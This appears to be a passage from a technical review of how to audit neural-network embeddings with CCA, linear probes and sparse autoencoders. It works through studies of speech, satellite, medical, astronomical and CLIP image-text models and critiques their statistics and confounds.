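Models that recover features close to the input, such as wav2vec 2.0, encode linguistic content best in their middle layers and lose content towards the end. In the 2023 study, scores for pronunciation, syntax and meaning peaked at layers 5 to 7 in the Base versions of these models. HuBERT and WavLM instead learn to predict cluster labels derived from a middle layer of an earlier network. They encoded phones best in their final layers, and their word scores also peaked later than those of wav2vec 2.0. Whisper, which OpenAI trained on transcribed recordings, encoded phones best at an intermediate layer, but its word score rose until the last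 layer. This fits its training task of outputting pieces of written words.

Two models that learned from images or video as well as sound show a different pattern. VG-HuBERT started from HuBERT and then learned to match spoken captions with pictures. Its phone score fell steeply in the last layers, while its word score fell less there than HuBERT's. AV-HuBERT, which learned from videos of people's lips, kept its phone information but had the lowest scores for syntax and meaning. Pasad suggests that lip movements give the model enough information to fill in hidden speech without needing deeper meaning.

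The released models compared here differ in several ways. For example, AV-HuBERT learned from recorded talks and most of the others from audiobooks. To isolate a cause, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect.

In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) examined two possible causes of the difference in behavior. One is the training objective. HuBERT chooses the right label for a hidden frame from all the labels, while wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive objective, choosing between the right label and a sample of wrong ones from the same recording. The other is iterative refinement. HuBERT trains in rounds, and the labels for each new round are made by clustering the previous network's representations, while wav2vec 2.0 trains in a single round and learns its labels as it goes.

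They built a version of HuBERT with the contrastive objective and trained both versions for two rounds, with 250,000 updates per round on 960 hours of audiobooks. First-round labels came from 100 clusters of simple acoustic features. Second-round labels came from 500 clusters of the sixth layer of the standard first-round HuBERT. Their scores depended on the round and hardly at all on the objective:

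| | First round, either objective | Second round, either objective |
|---|---|---|
| Highest word score | About 0.60, at layers 6 and 7 | About 0.66, at layer 9 |
| Word score in the last layers | Near its initial level | Much smaller fall |
| Phone score after layer 9 | Falls drastically | No such fall |
| Speaker score in the last layers | At its highest | Drops |

The first-round models behaved like wav2vec 2.0. Huo and Dunbar also trained a wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, the same number as in two rounds of HuBERT training, and its curves still resembled those of the first-round models. A third round of HuBERT raised the word score further, left the phone score about the same, and lowered the speaker score in the last layers.

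This is strong evidence that the objective doesn't explain the difference, at least for these three properties and models of this size. Huo and Dunbar trained each model only once, but the effect of the second round appeared under both objectives. It is less clear which part of refinement matters, because the second round changes the source of the labels, increases their number from 100 to 500 and restarts the network from random values. The long wav2vec 2.0 run isn't a clean control for training time, because that model also learns its labels differently. A first-round HuBERT trained for 500,000 updates would be a better control.

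The result fits Pasad's comparison of released models. She had suggested that the layer supplying the training target might matter more than the form of the objective.

### Do the curves predict task performance?

Pasad tested this on six models. She froze each model and trained a small predictor on one layer at a time for four tasks: recognising phones, transcribing speech, identifying the intent of a spoken command and identifying its general scenario. Across the layers of all six models, higher projection-weighted scores generally went with better performance. Linear classifier accuracy predicted task performance well within most models but less well between them, because many layers with equally high accuracy performed differently on the tasks. CKA scores stayed low and varied considerably among layers that performed equally well.

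The word-identity score was the most useful for choosing a layer. Its rank correlation with performance averaged 0.90 over ten combinations of task and model. Pasad compared this with a common alternative, in which a predictor receives all the layers and learns a weight for each. The rank correlation between those weights and the performance of single layers averaged only 0.66. For most tasks, the best single layer did at least as well as the weighted combination.

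A correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers are similar. Two curves that each rise and fall once will correlate strongly if they peak in roughly the same place, even if the two properties are unrelated. The word score may therefore locate the useful layers well even if the task did not require word identity. It even tracked phone recognition better than the phone score did, largely because the phone score worked poorly for the two versions of the data2vec model. The scores also cannot predict whether training will succeed. Two late layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model scored a respectable 0.6, but the speech recognisers trained on them never converged.

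An experiment in the 2021 study is more convincing because it tested a change that the curves suggested. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 had lost much of their phone and word information, and they changed the most during fine-tuning for speech recognition. Pasad and colleagues guessed that these layers were a poor starting point, so they reset the top layers to random values before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting three layers reduced the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting one layer reduced it from 11.3% to 10.9%. Resetting therefore helped mostly when there was little transcribed speech to correct what those layers had learned.

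### What a peak can mean

Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the output as a whole can't contain more information about the recording than its input did. A peak at one layer therefore doesn't show that the layer's whole output contains the most information about a property. The vectors for one word can still gain information, because attention brings it in from elsewhere in the recording. Attention can also spread information about a word over other frames. Pasad and colleagues attribute possible rises and falls in their curves to these two processes.

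An auditor can test whether information has spread to neighbouring frames by including those frames in the analysis. If the late layers then score as well as the middle ones, the information has moved rather than disappeared. The result also depends on how the auditor runs the model. When Pasad and colleagues hid parts of the recordings, as in training, and examined only the hidden segments, phone and word information increased in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 and decreased in the others.

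A peak in canonical correlation may also occur because a layer arranges the same information more linearly, so that a weighted sum can recover a property that previously required a nonlinear probe. To check, the auditor can train a more flexible probe at every layer, along with a control task. If the probe's accuracy stays flat where the canonical correlation rises, the arrangement has changed but the amount of information probably hasn't.

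In the 2023 study, the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM had similar word-identity scores but differed greatly at judging whether two clips contain the same word. The gap was largest when Pasad and colleagues averaged each clip's frames and compared the averages directly. It shrank when they matched the clips frame by frame, allowing for differences in speed. When they trained a small recurrent network on frames from telephone conversations, the two models reached 0.93 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both representations therefore contained nearly enough information for the task, but wav2vec 2.0's needed more processing to extract it.

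The remaining possibility is that the layer contains less unrelated variation. One way this can affect the score is through the projection weights, when they are computed from the layer's representation. Suppose two pairs of variates have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is 0.34 if the first pair has 30% of the weight and 0.66 if it has 70%. Rescaling the directions can produce this difference by itself, while the unweighted mean stays at 0.5. A peak that appears only in the weighted score is therefore suspect. In Pasad's comparison the two scores followed similar curves, so the weighting is unlikely to have created the peaks in the speech models.

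Speaker variation can also affect the correlations themselves. Suppose a direction is the sum of a phone signal and speaker variation, each with variance 1. Its correlation with the phone signal is 0.71. If a later layer reduces the variance of the speaker variation to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.89 even though the phone signal is the same. CCA can avoid this only if other coordinates allow it to subtract the speaker variation.

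Something similar could have happened in the second round of HuBERT training, when word scores in the last layers rose and speaker scores fell. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the model represents words better at the expense of information about the speaker. But removing speaker variation might raise the word score by itself. Adjusting for speaker identity with partial CCA in each round could separate these explanations. If the difference in word scores between the rounds disappeared, reduced speaker variation would be enough to explain it; otherwise, the second round must have changed how the layers represent words in some other way.

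## Checking image embeddings against physical and medical measurements

Instruments can measure many things that images show. For example, a weather station records the temperature of a place in a satellite photo, and a laboratory analyses the blood of a patient whose eye was scanned. An auditor of image embeddings can therefore fill the table with physical quantities instead of labels for words and sounds. These quantities are sometimes less independent of the images than they look, and the scores researchers compute from them measure different things.

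### Land and climate in 64 numbers

Rahman's random forests recovered 12 of his 26 environmental quantities from AlphaEarth embeddings with an $R^2$ above 0.90. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, a later paper by Rahman and two colleagues, reports 14, including temperature and elevation, each with an $R^2$ close to 0.97. The higher count presumably includes results from his neural network, which did better than the random forests on annual precipitation.

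Both of those predictors are nonlinear. The third method in Rahman's study, rank correlation, compares one coordinate with one quantity and gives no $R^2$ for the whole embedding. So the 14 high scores show that the 64 numbers contain the information, but not that a weighted sum can recover it, and they can't be read as squared canonical correlations. An auditor has to run linear and nonlinear predictors on the same targets to find out how much of the information a linear predictor can recover. El Moussaoui and colleagues did this with ridge regression and a random forest on 272 targets that summarise satellite time series. Where the random forest does clearly better on held-out data, some of the information is available only through nonlinear combinations of coordinates.

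Rahman's sample points lie only about 2.75 km apart, so he also tested his predictors on held-out blocks of two degrees by two degrees, roughly 200 km on a side. $R^2$ fell by only 0.017 on average, so the predictors did not depend mainly on memorising nearby points. The average could still hide a large fall for one quantity, and every block lies in the contiguous United States, so the test provides little evidence about the tropics or the Arctic. The relations between coordinates and quantities were also stable from year to year, with a mean correlation of 0.963, but this is less impressive because the places were the same each year and quantities such as elevation hardly change.

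AlphaEarth's training included climate records and elevation, so the table is not fully independent of the model. But Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) explain in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that decoders were trained to reconstruct these data from the embedding, and that Google produced the released embeddings from optical and radar imagery alone. AlphaEarth therefore does infer temperature and elevation from images, though it was trained to do so. A high score would be more surprising for a quantity not closely related to any training target.

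### What a single coordinate means

Scientists are used to satellite products in which each band measures one thing, so they want to know what each of AlphaEarth's 64 coordinates represents. In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) investigated this with more than 130,000 small experiments. In each, they chose a land-cover class, such as mangroves or cropland, and a region that contained it, then trained a classifier built from decision trees to separate that class from the other ten. They ranked the coordinates by how much the trees relied on them and retrained using only the top-ranked ones. Depending on the class, 2 to 12 coordinates were enough to reach 98% of the performance achieved with all 64. They describe some coordinates as specialists, which matter for particular classes, and others as generalists, which many classes share.

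These results are better evidence of redundancy than of specialisation. One coordinate ranked among the top two in 16% of the experiments on snow and ice, five times the 3% expected if all 64 were equally useful, but in the other 84% the classifiers relied more on other coordinates. The same coordinate ranked in the top two in 9% of the shrubland experiments. Each experiment also ranked the coordinates separately for its own region, so the small numbers of coordinates describe what a local classifier needs, and two that suffice in one place may fail in another. Because the classifiers were nonlinear, a coordinate can also rank highly without correlating with the class. For example, the trees might use it only in the middle of its range.

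The geometry paper offers a reason to expect this kind of local variation. Its first measurement is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance and 64 if every direction holds the same amount. For AlphaEarth it is 13.3, so the 64 coordinates overlap heavily. At 10,000 locations the researchers then took the 100 nearest neighbours and found the direction in which those neighbours varied most. Its average alignment with the main direction for the whole country, measured as the absolute cosine between them, was 0.17. Two random directions in 64 dimensions would give about 0.10.

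The paper also reports ridge regressions for six properties, including precipitation and temperature, at three scales: the whole country, five regions, and small neighbourhoods. The directions of these linear probes rotated substantially from place to place. A direction fitted to the whole country may separate deserts from rainforests but poorly distinguish two neighbouring valleys. The rotation is probably smaller than it appears, because each local probe estimated 64 weights from 100 locations, and some of the disagreement must be estimation error.

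### Eye scans and blood chemistry

In *Ophthalmic imaging as a measure of cardiovascular and neurological health*, Julian, Dou and colleagues (2025) ran CCA on embeddings of eye images from UK Biobank, a British health study. The images were photographs of the back of the eye and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to make a cross-section of the retina. For each type of image, they trained an autoencoder to compress each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. They then paired the embeddings with measurements of 251 metabolites, substances that circulate in the blood.

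The first canonical correlation was 0.44 for the photographs, from 16,917 people, and 0.36 for the OCT scans, from 27,849 people. They also kept a second pair of variates for the photographs, with a correlation of 0.39. To test these values, they shuffled the blood data 1,000 times and reran the analysis each time. All the p-values were below 0.001.

With 256 coordinates and 251 columns, chance alone produces sizeable correlations even in samples this large. The largest correlation between unrelated data would be about 0.24 for the photographs and 0.19 for the OCT scans, according to Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formula. The measured correlations, 0.44 and 0.36, are well above these levels. Correcting for the number of dimensions lowers them to about 0.41 and 0.34, so overfitting accounts for little of the result. But a correlation of 0.41 means that the best weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates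 explains 17% of the variance in the combination of metabolites it matches best, and probably much less of the variance in most single metabolites.

Measures of the fats and proteins that carry cholesterol in the blood dominated the variates. In the OCT analysis, "Cholesterol in large HDL" (high-density lipoprotein, one of these carriers) had by far the largest weight. Many of the 251 columns measure closely related amounts, so a large weight on one column may partly offset the weight on another. The data therefore support the general label "lipid metabolism" better than a claim about large HDL particles.

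Confounding is a bigger worry than chance. Women have more HDL cholesterol than men on average, and blood fats change with age. If the embeddings encode age and sex, they will correlate with blood fats even if the retina contains no other information about blood fats. Julian and colleagues adjusted for age and sex when they predicted future disease, but they mention neither that adjustment nor a held-out sample when describing the CCA. They also traced some of the embeddings' associations with disease to image artefacts, such as those a cataract produces, and to the background colour of the eye, which they suggest may reflect ancestry and age. Partial CCA controlling for age, sex and ancestry would show how much of the 0.44 remains.

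### Brain scans and the area of a radar plot

In *DUNE*, Barba, Bagley and colleagues (2025) used CCA to choose between encoders. They trained four autoencoders on brain MRIs and applied them to scans of 19,955 UK Biobank participants. For comparison, they computed radiomics features, which are hand-designed measures of brightness, texture and shape. Their table had 284 variables in seven categories: acquisition settings, brain volumes, demographics, vascular conditions, use of substances such as alcohol, psychiatric traits and genes.

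They ran CCA separately for each category and squared the first canonical correlation, which gave each encoder seven $R^2$ values. They plotted these values on a radar chart with one axis per category and used the area of the resulting polygon as the encoder's summary score. The best autoencoder scored 1.81, and radiomics came second with 1.48.

For seven evenly spaced axes, the area is

$$A=\tfrac12\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{7}\right)\left(r_1r_2+r_2r_3+\dots+r_7r_1\right),$$

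where $r_i$ is the $R^2$ for category $i$. The maximum is about 2.74. An encoder with the same $R^2$ in every category would need 0.81 to reach an area of 1.81, and 0.74 to reach 1.48. Because the formula multiplies neighbouring values, the order of the axes affects the score. An encoder with an $R^2$ of 1 in three categories and 0 in the other four scores 0.78 if the three are next to each other and 0 if no two of them are. A plain average of the seven values would avoid this problem.

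The number of dimensions in each embedding also matters. Radiomics produced 2,264 numbers per person, and the autoencoders produced between 2,000 and 10,000. If Barba's group fitted CCA to the full embeddings of all 19,955 people, the radiomics features would explain about 11% of the variance in a column of random numbers by chance, and the autoencoder embeddings would explain between 10% and 50%. This could account for part of the gap between 1.81 and 1.48. The group's cross-validated predictions are better evidence, because chance patterns don't carry over to held-out people. The same autoencoder gave the best predictions overall, although other methods did better on substance use, genes and vascular conditions.

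That autoencoder was also the worst at reconstructing scans. Its reconstructions scored 72% on a standard measure of image similarity, while those of an otherwise similar network with skip connections scored 99%. Skip connections carry detail from early layers directly to the output, so without them everything needed for the reconstruction has to pass through the embedding. An auditor therefore can't use reconstruction quality to judge how much clinical information an embedding holds.

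### Scanner settings in the embedding

One of the seven categories on the radar plot is acquisition settings, so an encoder scores higher if it encodes how the scanner was set up, which is a fault for most medical purposes. Barba and colleagues drew the embeddings as a two-dimensional map and coloured each scan by the position of the scanner table. The winning autoencoder and radiomics both showed a clear pattern, even though the researchers had removed the skull from every image, corrected uneven brightness and warped each brain to a common template.

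The trace was stronger in a collection of schizophrenia scans from two studies that used different scanning protocols. A classifier trained on the embeddings identified the study perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The AUC for diagnosing schizophrenia was 0.64.

Barba and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings might capture technical differences. But the embeddings also predicted sex, tumour mutations and a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease in several independent collections, which the researchers would not expect if the embeddings mainly recorded scanner artefacts. This is a good argument that the embeddings contain biological information, but the perfect score for study of origin shows that they contain technical information too. The researchers also evaluated their predictors by cross-validation, so a predictor could have relied on scanner differences within a collection. Training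 the schizophrenia classifier on one study and testing it on the other would be a stricter test.

### Galaxies and linear probes

Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, provide a counterpart that uses linear probes instead of CCA. They took about 45,000 galaxies with images from both the Subaru telescope in Hawaii and the James Webb Space Telescope. For each galaxy they had three physical properties:

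- redshift, the stretching of its light, which indicates its distance;
- stellar mass;
- specific star formation rate, the rate at which it forms stars relative to its mass.

They froze models from several families, almost all trained on everyday images and text, and fitted a linear probe for each property with ten-fold cross-validation. A linear probe for a single column is equivalent to CCA, so these $R^2$ values, unlike Rahman's, are held-out versions of squared canonical correlations.

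Larger models generally did better. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average $R^2$ was 0.59 for the Subaru images and 0.51 for the Webb images, and the trend remained after the researchers adjusted for model family. Three families are worth separating from the rest:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AstroPT, trained mainly on galaxy images | 15 to 850 million | In line with general-purpose models of similar size |
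| DINOv3, smaller models trained to imitate a large one | 21 million to 6.7 billion | Scores held steady or rose with size, but the embeddings became less like those of other families |
| PaliGemma, an image-text model | 3 to 28 billion | The largest version recovered less than the smaller ones |

PaliGemma's developers enlarged only the part that processes language and left the image encoder the same size, which explains the result. When Borrell's group probed the model layer by layer, the scores fell as the representation passed through the language part, the opposite of what an auditor would have expected from the total number of parameters alone.

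The physical labels are not fully independent of the images, because astronomers computed all three properties from images by fitting template spectra to each galaxy's brightness at many wavelengths. Mass also rises with redshift in the sample, because distant galaxies look faint and only the more massive ones are bright enough to be included. Borrell and colleagues found that the probe directions for mass and redshift overlap in a way consistent with this selection effect, so the overlap does not show that the models have learned a physical law linking mass to distance.

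The study also compared embeddings with each other. Within a model family, pairs of models whose embeddings gave galaxies similar nearest neighbours tended to recover more physical information, with rank correlations of about 0.7. CKA scores showed no significant trend. A low CKA score between two encoders is therefore weak evidence that they differ in the physical properties an auditor could recover.

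### Finding features first

All these audits start from a table that someone drew up in advance. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order, because it first breaks the embedding into features and the auditor looks for matching records afterwards. For an embedding $e$, it computes

$$z=S(W_{\text{enc}}\,e+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $e$, and $S$ sets all but a few of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat e$ is as close to $e$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the embedding space.

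Young and Keshav extended their work on the Dixie Fire to 3,940 mapped events and crop areas on six continents, using AlphaEarth and Tessera, a similar set of embeddings with 128 coordinates. For each type of event, they selected features using some of the cases, then checked whether the same features peaked in the right period for the rest. The features did so for 85% of disturbances, ranging from 62% for Australian fires to 100% for landslides after heavy rain. Random sets of features reached about 37% in both cases.

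The crop features are easier to interpret than raw coordinates. On the Iowa tile, 91% of the pixels where the corn feature was active were corn, compared with 45% of all pixels in the tile. In fields that switched from corn to soy the following year, the share of pixels with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, so the feature evidently tracks the crop rather than a permanent quality of the field.

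The features separated severe wildfires from mild prescribed burns, but they did not reliably distinguish between forest canopy losses caused by wind, beetles and logging. Young and Keshav conclude that the embeddings record what happened to the surface but not why. A table with a column for "storm damage" but none for the other causes might have produced a high correlation and hidden this limit.

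### Sparse features without a learned meaning

Benson and colleagues tested how much of this tidiness comes from training. They compared sparse autoencoders with a control whose decoder directions were random and fixed, so only its encoder was trained. They counted how many of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature picked out with an AUC of at least 0.65.

On AlphaEarth, a typical raw coordinate matched 12 groups, while 88% of the sparse features matched one or none. The control produced the same pattern, so a low number of matches per feature is a consequence of sparsity and isn't evidence that a feature is meaningful. Training did improve reconstruction, with the trained versions leaving only an eighth as much of the embedding's variance unexplained.

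Most of the sparse features matched no group, partly because the matching threshold excludes features that are active on only a small part of a class. To reach an AUC of 0.65 by being active on a class, a feature must be active on at least 30% of that class's pixels. In the main comparison, about 16 of 1,024 features were active at each pixel, so the average feature was active on only 1.6% of pixels. A feature that perfectly marked a crop covering 10% of cropland would score 0.55 and count as unmatched. Unmatched features may therefore be meaningless or more specific than the maps' classes.

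The control is also relevant to the fire and crop results. Young and Keshav compared their chosen features with random selections from the same trained dictionary. This shows that the chosen features did better than others in that dictionary, but not that a dictionary of random directions would have done worse. Repeating the dating test with a fixed random decoder would answer that question.

### Clinical features from three kinds of record

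Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, applied the features-first approach to hospital data from 41,628 patients. They took embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, each from a separate model, and trained a sparse autoencoder for each kind of record on 14,652 of the patients. This gave 4,285 features. They tested every feature against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after the scan. To correct for running 604,185 tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by that number.

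The analysis left 4,463 associations involving 397 features, which the researchers call concepts. One feature, from radiology reports, corresponds to cirrhosis of the liver with swollen veins. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature was associated with 2.45 times the odds of later liver cancer in the original group and between 1.64 and 2.55 times the odds in three others. Of all the associations, 69% held up in other patients from the same site and 74% held up at a second site. At a third site, where the researchers tested only scans and reports, 55% did.

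Several features corresponded to tubes, drains and the after-effects of surgery. These can confound a prediction, as a scanner setting can, because patients with a drain are usually sicker. DUNE's auditors could check table position because they had a column for it, whereas Glyph isolated the medical devices without a column for them. Nearly half of the concepts from scans were not consistently mentioned in the radiologists' reports, so a table built from those reports would have missed them or recorded them badly.

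The 397 concepts cover only part of what the embeddings encode. The researchers chose the 141 diagnoses because the embeddings predicted them well, and kept only features that raised the risk of at least one. This removed more than 90% of the features, including any that were protective or unrelated to disease. The choice of diagnoses therefore limited what the audit could find, much as the choice of columns limits CCA. The diagnoses also came from hospital codes, which Holland and colleagues note can be incomplete and differ between institutions.

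### What each route can miss

CCA with a fixed table can't detect properties that have no column in the table. But if a well-measured property has a near-zero correlation with the embedding in a large sample, a linear probe can't recover it from the embedding. The lack of a matching feature in a sparse autoencoder doesn't support the same conclusion, because the property may be spread over several features, or the autoencoder may have dropped it because it contributed little to the reconstruction.

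In the earlier example with two coordinates, an autoencoder that reproduced only their sum would reconstruct the embedding well but lose most of the information about $y$. CCA would still find that information in the difference between the coordinates, even though the difference varies little.

Sparse features are more useful for suggesting columns that nobody thought to include. An auditor who finds a feature for surgical drains can record drains for every patient, add them to the table and adjust for them with partial CCA. An auditor can also use the fixed table to check an apparent gap in the features. Young and Keshav could detect small, quickly recovering fires in Tessera's embeddings but not in AlphaEarth's. A linear probe trained on maps of such fires would show whether AlphaEarth's 64 numbers lack this information or the sparse autoencoder did not learn a feature for it.

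## Separating what images and text each contribute

When an auditor recovers a patient's age from a model that reads both scans and reports, the age may come from the scan, the report or both. A high correlation between the scan and report representations does not show which. Its meaning depends on how such models learn from paired scans and reports.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

OpenAI trained CLIP, the best-known image-text model, on 400 million images with accompanying text. One encoder turns each image into a vector of length 1, and a second encoder does the same for the text. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs and minimises the loss

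$$L=-\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

together with its mirror image, which swaps the roles of images and text. The dot product $x_i\cdot y_i$ is the similarity between image $i$ and its own text, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much small differences matter. The loss is low when matched pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. Researchers call this contrastive training.

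Only the differences between similarities affect the loss. For a batch of two pairs, a matched similarity of 0.3 and a mismatched similarity of 0.1 give the same loss as 0.8 and 0.6. Training therefore doesn't require an image and its caption to have nearly the same embedding, and in practice they don't. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) describes CLIP's image and text embeddings as so far apart that a linear classifier can separate them, which is known as the modality gap.

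If an auditor puts image and text embeddings into one matrix, the gap between them will probably produce a leading direction that only distinguishes images from text. CCA avoids this by keeping the two kinds of embedding separate and subtracting the mean of each.

The size of the gap is also a poor indicator of how well a model relates images to text. In *Beyond Symmetric Alignment*, Gambetti, Soares and Han (2026) tested 13 general-purpose image-text models on everyday photographs and on medical images. The gap, relative to the spread of the embeddings, averaged 0.73 on the photographs and 0.72 on the medical images. But the difference in similarity between matched and mismatched pairs fell from 0.20 on the photographs to 0.04 on the medical images.

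Even without the gap, image and text representations would differ. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) compared the similarity of pairs of photographs from COCO, a captioned image dataset, with the similarity of their captions. For example, two street scenes had an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. The typical discrepancy between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. The discrepancy between CLIP's own two encoders was only slightly smaller, at 2.9 times.

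The baseline is low because the two text models came from the same family. CLIP's image encoder differed from another vision model by 10.9 times the baseline. This is more than either image-text comparison, so the measure reflects more than the difference between images and text. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map can translate every concept from one side to the other. CCA can still succeed then, since it only looks for some directions that match.

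### Contrastive alignment and CCA

The loss above splits into two terms:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_i x_i\cdot y_i+\frac1N\sum_i\log\sum_j\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau).$$

The first term of CLIP's loss pulls matched pairs together, and the second pushes mismatched pairs apart. Gordon and colleagues point out that if the image and text embeddings are both whitened, the first term is proportional to the sum of correlations that CCA maximises. This result doesn't cover the second term, and CLIP's training doesn't whiten the embeddings, so a trained CLIP model isn't a CCA solution.

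The connection is exact for a simpler objective that uses linear encoders and only the distance between matched pairs. This objective needs a constraint, because two encoders that always output zero would match perfectly. Suppose that every output $u$ of the image encoder and $v$ of the text encoder must have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(u-v)^2=1+1-2\rho=2(1-\rho),$$

and making the distance small is the same as making the correlation $\rho$ large. If the outputs on each side must also be uncorrelated with each other, the solution is CCA. Kamai, Van Assel and colleagues (2026), in *When to Align, When to Predict*, reach the same solution with a slightly different constraint.

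Unlike alignment, cross-modal prediction trains a model to produce one side from the other through a narrow layer. The linear version is reduced-rank regression, whose predictions depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. It whitens the source but not the target, so it favours whatever varies most in the target.

Both methods can pick up the wrong shared variation. Suppose each hospital in a collection has its own scanner and its own template for reports. Scans and reports then share a hospital signal as well as a disease signal. Let the disease signal have variance $s$ on both sides, with added noise of variance $g_x$ in the source and $g_y$ in the target. Let the hospital signals correlate at $\nu$ and have variance $v$ in the target. Each method ranks the two signals by these values:

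| | Disease | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | $s/\sqrt{(s+g_x)(s+g_y)}$ | $\nu$ |
| Prediction | $s/\sqrt{s+g_x}$ | $\nu\sqrt{v}$ |

With room for only one direction, a method recovers the disease if its value in the first column is larger. Setting $s$, $g_x$ and $g_y$ to 1 gives 0.50 for alignment and 0.71 for prediction, and all four outcomes are possible:

| Hospital correlation $\nu$ | Target variance $v$ | Hospital value, alignment | Hospital value, prediction | What recovers the disease |
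|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Both |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Alignment only |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Prediction only |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |

Alignment is vulnerable to nuisance that the two sides share almost perfectly, even if it accounts for little of their variance, while prediction is vulnerable to nuisance that is prominent in the target. The last comparison assumes that $\nu$ stays fixed as $v$ grows. If the extra variance in the target is unrelated to the source, $\nu$ falls and $\nu\sqrt v$ doesn't change.

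On COCO, Kamai and colleagues found that predicting text from images did about 10 percentage points better than alignment when the images were clean. The advantage shrank as they distorted the images, which fits the formula for a noisier source. Alignment was insensitive to the distortion. The formula does not clearly predict this, since $g_x$ lowers alignment's disease value too.

They also paired the spectra of stars with brightness records from two space telescopes, Kepler and TESS. With Kepler records, alignment predicted a star's age with an $R^2$ of 0.62, compared with 0.43 from spectra alone and 0.47 from brightness alone. With TESS records, alignment reached only 0.43, worse than the 0.50 from spectra alone. TESS brightness alone predicted age worse than guessing the mean, so there may have been little for any method to gain from adding it.

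The researchers needed a subsample of stars with known surface gravity to predict which case applies. They used it to classify the matched directions as signal or nuisance, because the pairs alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

### Putting names on the shared directions

Gordon and colleagues used CCA to break CLIP embeddings into named concepts. Their method, SCoCCA, works as follows.

1. **Align.** Run CCA on paired image and text embeddings. Multiply the image weights by the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, which turns them from filters into patterns.
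2. **Match.** Take 500 random classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and average the image embeddings in each class. Assign one class to each pattern so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible.
3. **Decompose.** Write a new image embedding as a weighted sum of the patterns, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Unlike in sparse CCA, the directions themselves are dense.
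4. **Swap.** Move the weight of one concept to another, for example from "cube" to "cylinder", and rebuild the embedding. An image generator can then draw the result.

The researchers compared SCoCCA with several other methods. SpLiCE represents a CLIP embedding as a sparse sum of text concepts, TCAV defines a direction for each concept from examples, Varimax rotates principal components, and K-means clusters the embeddings. The researchers measured the effect of each edit with a classifier trained on the ImageNet classes.

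| Measure | SCoCCA | SpLiCE | TCAV | Varimax | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in a class's probability after removing its concept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Rise in the new class's probability after a swap | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Similarity of the rest of the embedding after a swap | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Classification accuracy from the rebuilt embedding | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
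| Relative reconstruction error | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity of the weights (1 is sparsest) | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

SCoCCA is clearly best at swapping concepts and reconstructing the embedding, and its accuracy nearly matches unmodified CLIP's 0.75. (The paper's text gives a reconstruction error of 0.02 instead of 0.04.) TCAV is better at removing a concept, and SpLiCE and K-means produce much sparser descriptions. SCoCCA's accuracy peaked when about half the weights were zero, which leaves around 250 active concepts per image, too many for a readable explanation.

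It is also unclear how much the text contributes. The concept bank consists of phrases such as "An image of a beagle". If every image in a class is paired with the same phrase, the text carries no more information than a class label. With 500 linearly independent phrases, CCA would then find the same directions as linear discriminant analysis on the labels, and a table with one column per class could replace the text encoder. Captions that describe individual images would better test what the images and text share.

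### Dividing a column between images and text

A table can show where a property is available. The auditor predicts one column three times, from the image embeddings, from the text embeddings and from both together, using the same kind of linear predictor and the same held-out inputs. Suppose the $R^2$ is 0.50 from images, 0.40 from text and 0.60 from both. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unique to images}&=0.60-0.40=0.20,\\
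\text{unique to text}&=0.60-0.50=0.10,\\
\text{common}&=0.50+0.40-0.60=0.30.
\end{aligned}$$

The three parts add up to 0.60, and neither the images nor the text explains the remaining 0.40. If the column is age, only the images supply 0.20 of the 0.50 that they explain, and the text could also supply the other 0.30.

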